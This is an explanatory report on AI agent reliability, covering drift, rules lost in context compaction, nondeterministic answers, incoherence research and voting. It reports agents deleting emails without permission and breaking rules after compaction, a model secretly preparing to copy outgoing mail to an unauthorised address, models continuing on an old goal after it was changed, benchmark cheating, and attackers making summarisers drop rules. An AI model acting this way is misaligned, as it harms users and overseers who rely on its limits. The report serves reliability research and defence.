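How long an agent can safely run depends partly on whether drift grows without limit. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports that in systems where several agents work together, drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, with half of the cases between 52 and 114. The decline then accelerated. Systems that had drifted succeeded at 50.6% of tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones.

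These numbers come from a simulation of 847 workflows, not from deployed agents. Rath modelled how agents based on GPT-4 and Claude 3 might behave, and set the correct answers through the simulation's own parameters. The results of such a simulation mostly follow from its assumptions, so if it assumes that agents' errors lead to further errors, the decline will accelerate. The median also depends on how drift is defined. Rath's method counts drift when a stability index stays below 0.75 for three measurements in a row, but the median of 73 interactions is for a fall below 0.85. That median should not guide decisions about when to restart a real agent.

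The mechanism behind the simulation is still plausible. Rath points out that one unnecessarily long answer sets a precedent for the next. The most effective remedy in the simulation was adding examples of the agents' early behaviour to the prompt, with more examples as drift increased. Real agents that copy patterns might well benefit from this, but both the drift and the estimated 70% reduction in it are hypothetical.

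Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a stable level. They used real models, in rewriting tasks with increasingly contradictory instructions and in simulated conversations between customers and service agents. At each turn t they compared the test model's probabilities for the next tokens, q, with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, p:

D = Σ q × ln(q / p)

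This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the two models agree exactly. The researchers then fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

change in D = a + b × D

If b is negative, divergence tends to move toward −a/b, shrinking when it is above that value and growing when it is below. With a = 6 and b = −0.3, for example, that value is 20, so a divergence of 10 would rise by 3 on the next turn and one of 30 would fall by 3.

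Reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the estimated balance for Llama 3.1 8B from 20.4 to 17.6. A judging model also rated the answers of all the tested models slightly higher with reminders. In some cases, drift resumed a few turns after a reminder.

The evidence that drift is bounded is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The conversations lasted only about eight to ten turns, and a series that short tends to produce a negative b even if its values wander at random. Llama's answers also differ from those of the reference model, GPT-4.1, on the first turn, so a steady divergence may show only that they are different models. The test models were also fairly small and old.

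Longer experiments have not settled whether drift stabilises. In both stock-trading studies, drift was generally greater after a longer period with the competing goal, but the longest period was 64 quarters. The level of drift matters more to an operator than whether it is stable, because an agent that settles at one forbidden action a day is still unusable. It is sensible to test the actual agent for as long as it will run in practice and record when it starts to break its rules.

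### Rules that disappear in a summary

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task approaches the limit, the agent's software usually has a model summarise the work so far, deletes the original text and continues from the summary. This process, called compaction, can remove accumulated bad examples. It can also remove the user's instructions, and the model's behaviour then changes suddenly instead of gradually.

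Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, showed that an agent can stop following a user's instruction after compaction, which replaces earlier conversation with a summary. Their experiment followed a reported incident in which an agent had deleted someone's emails. They asked an agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, and added "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30. The summary had lost the instruction in 75 sessions, including 28 of those 30. When the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, violations fell to 13.

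An agent that breaks a rule after compaction may do so because the summary left out the rule, or because it has trouble with long texts. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) separates these explanations. In 1,323 test episodes with seven models, an agent had a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, and later received a request that would break it. No model broke a rule with the full text in view. After compaction, the models broke rules 30% of the time on average, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2.5. In a further test, GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, and never when the rule was put back into the same summary.

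The quality of the summary mattered more than the agent that read it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of episodes when it worked from its own summaries, but in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. A company that tests an agent with one summarising model and then switches to a cheaper one could therefore lose its safeguards without changing the agent. Summarising weakened ordinary company rules far more than bans on obviously harmful acts, such as revealing a customer's social security number, because models tend to refuse such acts without any instruction. An attacker can also plant text that makes the summariser drop a rule.

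Stronger models also lose rules when their earlier work is summarised. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents long programming tasks with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. The first summary left out about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth about two, although the model was explicitly instructed to keep constraints. Each new summary starts from the previous one, so a lost rule does not come back. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.8 and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7.

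Wang and colleagues found that summaries and other ways of shortening a conversation kept 17% of users' constraints on average, while Salle and colleagues found that 81% survived in real coding sessions. The 17% figure is probably too low for good products, because it includes crude methods such as keeping only the last five turns. Many of the test conversations were also joined together from unrelated ones, so a summariser could reasonably have assumed that an early instruction no longer applied.

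The 81% is less reassuring than it looks because summaries lost 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone, compared with only 6% of the requirements about what to build. An agent can often work out what it is building by rereading its files, but a ban on changing one of them may exist only in the conversation.

Users may not notice when compaction drops a rule. For the models with the largest context windows, Salle and colleagues found that task scores barely changed with the frequency of compaction, so a user who looks only at the finished program would see no problem until the agent did something forbidden. They did not find that lost rules caused cheating. In their runs, cheating began before the first compaction, and an agent that is already cheating may be less likely to copy the rule into its summary.

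A list of failure modes written beforehand could easily have included "the summary omits a prohibition", at least after OpenAI found in October 2025 that repeated summaries made Codex worse. This failure is also easy to test for, because software can compare the rules before and after each summary.

The best countermeasure is to keep the rules outside the summary. Wang and colleagues had a separate program extract the user's constraints and attach them to each summary, which preserved more than 90% of them. Chen's version reinserts the original rules after every compaction, which brought violations back to 0% and took only about 47 tokens. Rules in the system prompt also survived in Chen's tests, because the software does not summarise that part. An operator can put permanent rules there, but a user who gives an instruction halfway through a task usually can't.

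*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests another approach, which is to shorten the context without rewriting it. In one comparison, agents that replaced old tool results with placeholders solved as many programming tasks as agents that used summaries, at lower cost. This comparison is poor evidence for the paper's conclusion that rewriting causes constraints to be lost because, as Salle and colleagues point out, both methods kept the original task prompt, so neither could have lost the rules it contained.

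An agent may drift even when the summary of its task is correct. *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a case that OpenAI published in November 2026. During a training run on 17 October, an internal research model was writing a document about health and fitness. The summary described the task accurately, but afterwards the agent looked for a script about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned, and eventually prepared programs that would secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised address. OpenAI's automatic monitoring found the case, and the programs never ran. Compaction seems to have triggered the change, but a single case can't establish why. Keeping rules outside the summary would not necessarily have helped, so agents that can send email also need a check on the action itself.

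### Resistance to drift and correction

Menon and colleagues warn that an agent immune to drift could also be dangerous. Agents currently cannot consistently pursue a goal over a long task, which offers some protection if the goal is harmful or deceptive. A more persistent agent might also lack corrigibility, the readiness to accept correction from people.

One of their experiments is relevant to this worry. An agent pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions without announcing it in the conversation. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably, including GPT-5.1, which had also resisted drift best. A model can therefore both resist drift and accept correction, probably because both require it to follow its current instructions instead of its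 past behaviour. But the experiment covers only goals that come from a prompt, so it can't show how a model would react if someone tried to change a goal it had acquired in training.

Countermeasures against drift can also stop an agent from following the user's current instructions. If software attaches "don't delete anything until I confirm" to every summary, the agent may still refuse after the user has confirmed. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites tests in which agents that only added to their memory did worse than agents with no memory once earlier facts had stopped being true. Deleting the contradicted entries kept the agents accurate. Software also needs to delete stored rules that no longer apply, and to record who gave each rule and who may withdraw it.

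## Answers that vary from one run to the next

An AI system can change its answer even without a long conversation. One customer of the refund shop asked the same question twice and got a yes and then a no, although nothing had changed in between. This instability can come from random sampling, the arithmetic on shared servers or small differences in wording.

### Sampling, shared servers and wording

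Much of the variation is deliberate, because the software draws each token at random. If "yes" has a probability of 70% and "no" has 30%, about three runs in ten will answer "no". Developers keep some randomness because it makes text more varied and can make agents more accurate. At a temperature of zero there is no random draw, so the same question should always get the same answer.

Models often give different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a large Qwen model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

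Thinking Machines Lab traced the variation to the way servers batch requests. Engineers had commonly blamed parallel processors, which finish their work in an unpredictable order. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of the additions can change the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together, and the order of its additions depends on the number of requests. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied, so one customer's answer can depend on how busy the service is.

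The lab fixed this by rewriting the operations so that they add numbers in the same order for every batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but processing was slower. A test with 1,000 requests to a smaller model took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the fix, and 42 seconds after the lab improved one of the operations.

On a shared server, making one user's output repeatable also slows down other users' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request in a batch of 11 needed repeatable output, the whole batch ran 56% slower. Faster methods are appearing, such as *CoRun* (2026), which controls the size of the batches instead of rewriting the operations and processes 15% to 324% more text than the lab's approach in the same time.

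Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer modes that are supposed to give identical results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the models' raw scores in these modes under different server conditions. Three of the four configurations gave matching scores every time with a Llama model, but all four produced mismatches with a Gemma model. A mismatch in the scores doesn't always change the text, but operators should test the mode with their own model before relying on it.

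Fixed arithmetic lets engineers repeat a failure at will, which they could not do with the compiler fault in Claude's servers. It does not make answers more accurate, and a question that gets a wrong answer will get the same wrong answer every time. A customer who words the question differently may still get a different answer.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure how sensitive agents are to wording by giving them five rewordings of each task, such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription". The score is the accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by the accuracy on the original tasks. In the results published in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the agents kept between 76% and 96% of their accuracy. The score cannot exceed 100%, so chance variation can only lower it, and some of the loss may not be due to wording.

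Irrelevant information does more damage than a change of wording. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added a red herring to questions from a graduate economics exam. Across 38 models, the share of answers with correct reasoning fell from 57.9% to 45.9%. This is a harsher test, though, because a red herring can also fool a person.

Testers listing failure modes in advance would easily include different answers to the same question. A much less obvious failure is that the answer depends on how busy the server is. Testers can check for this by sending one prompt many times at temperature zero, at quiet and busy hours.

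### What an average hides

If a system succeeds 90% of the time and its runs are independent, it succeeds on all of eight runs only

0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

of the time. The arithmetic that helps an attacker who can keep trying works against an operator who needs every run to succeed.

Two systems with the same average can behave very differently:

| | Always fails on the same tenth of tasks | Fails one run in ten on every task |
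|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Succeeds in all of eight runs | 90% of tasks | 43% of tasks |
| Succeeds in at least one of eight runs | 90% of tasks | Almost 100% of tasks |

The average success rate doesn't show which tasks succeeded. If a system always fails on the same tasks, staff can find those tasks and give them to a person. If any task can fail on some runs, staff can't avoid failures this way, but a second attempt will usually work. Researchers therefore report both pass^k, the share of tasks on which all k runs succeed, and pass@k, the share on which at least one does.

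An agent's overall score can stay stable while its results on individual tests change. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a coding agent based on GLM-5.1 through 32 test scenarios five times, and the overall score varied by only about one point out of 100. Yet the agent had mixed results on 16 of the scenarios. It passed 15 every time and failed one every time.

The gap between solving a problem at least once and solving it every time can be wide. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), an agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted 107 planning and optimisation problems three times each. It solved 47 of them at least once but only 14 every time. Of the 34 hardest problems, it solved 11 at least once and one every time.

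Newer models have the same problem to different degrees. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks with several agents. The share of tasks whose results varied ranged from 18% for GPT-Sol to 46% for Sonnet. In a larger set of 87 tasks, Sonnet passed 24 at least once and 12 every time. A benchmark that runs each task once could count any of those 24 as a success, so the instability could go unnoticed until a user repeated the task.

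Other failures recur from one run to the next. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at analytical tasks. On one group of tasks, 11 of 13 agents did not solve any task on all three attempts, and the same failures came back each time. On another group, if GPT-6 Astra solved a task at all, it solved it all three times.

Instability also makes models hard to compare. In *Business Arena* (2026), where agents run simulated businesses, 35% of the variation in scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same model. A ranking based on one run per model could easily put two similar models in the wrong order.

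### Is AI a "hot mess"?

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that fears about misaligned AI assume an extremely consistent machine, whereas people, the most intelligent creatures known, are "a hot mess" of conflicting aims. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested a version of this idea. They asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things each time, and split the error on each question into two parts:

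error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much individual answers differ from that average. They define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

Suppose a question has two options and a model picks the wrong one in a fraction q of runs. If we use squared error and ignore a constant factor, the error is q, bias² is q² and the variance is q(1 − q). Incoherence, the variance divided by the error, is then 1 − q.

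| Wrong answers | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

The researchers' main results use a measure based on the probabilities models gave to each option, but they report similar patterns with squared errors. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real programming problems, and questions about safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers per question. They also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

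Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning. Long reasoning usually means a hard question, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent, although about equally accurate. However, a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Length may therefore be partly a symptom, since a model that is stuck may keep reasoning for longer and then guess.

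Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but about as incoherent or slightly more so on the hardest ones. In the imitation task, bias fell faster than variance as model size increased. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

### Objections to the conclusion

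The essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that incoherence is a share of the error and does not measure its size. A nearly perfect model can be highly incoherent if its few remaining errors vary, and it could still pursue a goal very effectively. In the two-option example, the models that are wrong 90% and 10% of the time have the same variance, but the better one is nine times as incoherent. One of the paper's researchers replied that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications. The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence".

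According to the essay, incoherence stayed level or fell as models grew in most of the experiments. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data and found that most conventional measures of consistency improved with model size.

Graham and colleagues add that even a perfectly coherent model may vary its answers because a question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference. They wrote 175 short, clear questions with high stakes or obvious answers, and collected 20 answers to each from every model. Another model grouped the answers into positions, treating two positions as different only if no one could sincerely hold both. Leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. Models that researchers had fine-tuned to misbehave were much less consistent, and one gave five incompatible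 identities when asked who it was.

These results don't directly contradict the finding about long reasoning, because clear questions with obvious answers don't test how a model fails on hard ones. But they show that high variance is weak evidence that a model lacks stable goals.

The experiments also leave out an important cause of consistent failure, a mismatch between what training rewards and what developers want. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks involved no serious mismatch of this kind, but they expect the resulting bias to dominate when training goals are badly specified. Such a mismatch caused ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025. The evidence is therefore fairly good that errors vary more on longer tasks, but weak that larger models are more erratic. It is too narrow to predict how systems with much greater capabilities will fail.

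### Reliability compared with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton, borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defined twelve measures.

| Dimension | What it covers | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeated runs under the same conditions | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, use of resources |
| Robustness | Small changes in conditions | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
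| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | Calibration, ability to tell successes from failures, and a score that combines both |
| Safety | Broken rules and their consequences | Share of tasks without violations, severity of violations |

The overall score averages the first three dimensions. Safety stays separate because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1%.

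The group tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the group used 26 of its tasks that other researchers had checked for errors. Every agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it.

Over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily, while reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. Agents tended to choose the same types of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can approach a task in more ways.

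Whether the improvement in reliability is small depends on how it is measured. In Princeton's ranking, overall reliability ranges from 0.69 for the lowest agent to 0.87 for the highest, while their accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 74.6%. The rise in reliability is smaller than the rise in accuracy, but it removes more than half of the shortfall from a perfect score.

The measure of outcome consistency also needs care. For a task with success rate p, it is

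(2p − 1)²

which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The least accurate agent scored 0.80, close to the 0.85 of the most accurate one, because an agent that nearly always fails is consistent. Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy, but this one isn't. A system that succeeds 90% of the time on average can't score below 0.64, whereas one that succeeds half the time can score 0.

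An earlier version of the formula gave a score of 0 to every task with mixed results, and four readers independently noticed the mistake. The group also found that agents could reach GAIA's answers through a file on the test computer or copies on the web. It corrected both problems before publishing the final paper.

According to Rabanser and colleagues, capability alone ensures reliability only when a model's accuracy is perfect, and agents are still far from that on realistic tasks. They also acknowledge that consistency isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool should give different ideas each time.

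### Errors that voting cannot remove

The simplest remedy for varying answers is to run the system several times and take the most common answer. If each run is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, a vote of three runs is right 97% of the time and a vote of five 99%, though five runs cost five times as much as one.

Voting reduces variance but not bias. When Hägele and colleagues averaged E answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to 1/E and bias stayed the same. On a question that a model gets right only 40% of the time, a majority vote over three runs can lower accuracy to 35% if the wrong runs agree with each other.

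Runs of one model often do share mistakes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the number of independent votes that N correlated runs are worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between errors. At ρ = 0.3, eight runs are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes. *Odds Law* (2026) applies the same formula with ρ = 0.1, where a thousand voters are equivalent to only about ten independent ones.

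Reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more likely to match. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models without changing their weights. On a set of mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers from the smaller model were the same rose from 38% to 51%, and it rose in all ten comparisons. Reasoning also cut the share of problems that the models usually got wrong from 37% to 14%, so voting (taking the most common answer across runs) was still about as useful overall. Giving more weight to confident answers did not help, and none of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark reliably beat a plain vote.

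Taking a vote among different models may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

When a model's answers disagree, it is often more useful to treat the disagreement as a warning than to take a vote. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) found that a vote of three runs scored 77.4, against 78.5 for an ordinary single call, and used disagreement to decide when to consult another model. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) describes a method that consults other models only when an answer changes between stages of the reasoning, which happened on about 17% of questions. The method beat ordinary reasoning in 12 of 14 tests.

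Neither method detects a model that gives the same wrong answer every time. That requires a check independent of the model, such as a unit test for a program or a lookup in the statute. Such a check takes little effort to run, but someone has to write it and keep it up to date. If the refund shop checked return deadlines with code and nobody updated the code after the law changed, the check would reject correct answers.

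### Agreement before an irreversible action

Running a model several times and voting on its answers is harmless because software can discard the losing ones. Hägele and colleagues note that voting is impractical for actions in the world, which an agent usually can't undo. Before an action such as sending an email, the agent can instead plan it three times without carrying it out, and stop to ask a person unless all three plans agree.

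Suppose each plan is right 90% of the time and errors are independent. All three are right 73% of the time, so a person has to review about 27% of cases. A wrong action goes ahead at most 0.1% of the time, when all three plans contain the same mistake. That is a lot of reviewing for routine emails but a reasonable amount for deleting a database. If the errors are not independent, the check offers less protection, because a mistake that appears in every plan goes unnoticed. A ban on deleting the database without confirmation therefore still has to be in code that the agent can't override.

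How closely an agent's runs must agree depends on who checks the result. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but is unacceptable if it acts alone. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends more test runs where results vary or mistakes are costly. It also recommends setting minimum scores before testing, which makes it harder for a company to lower the standard after a disappointing result.
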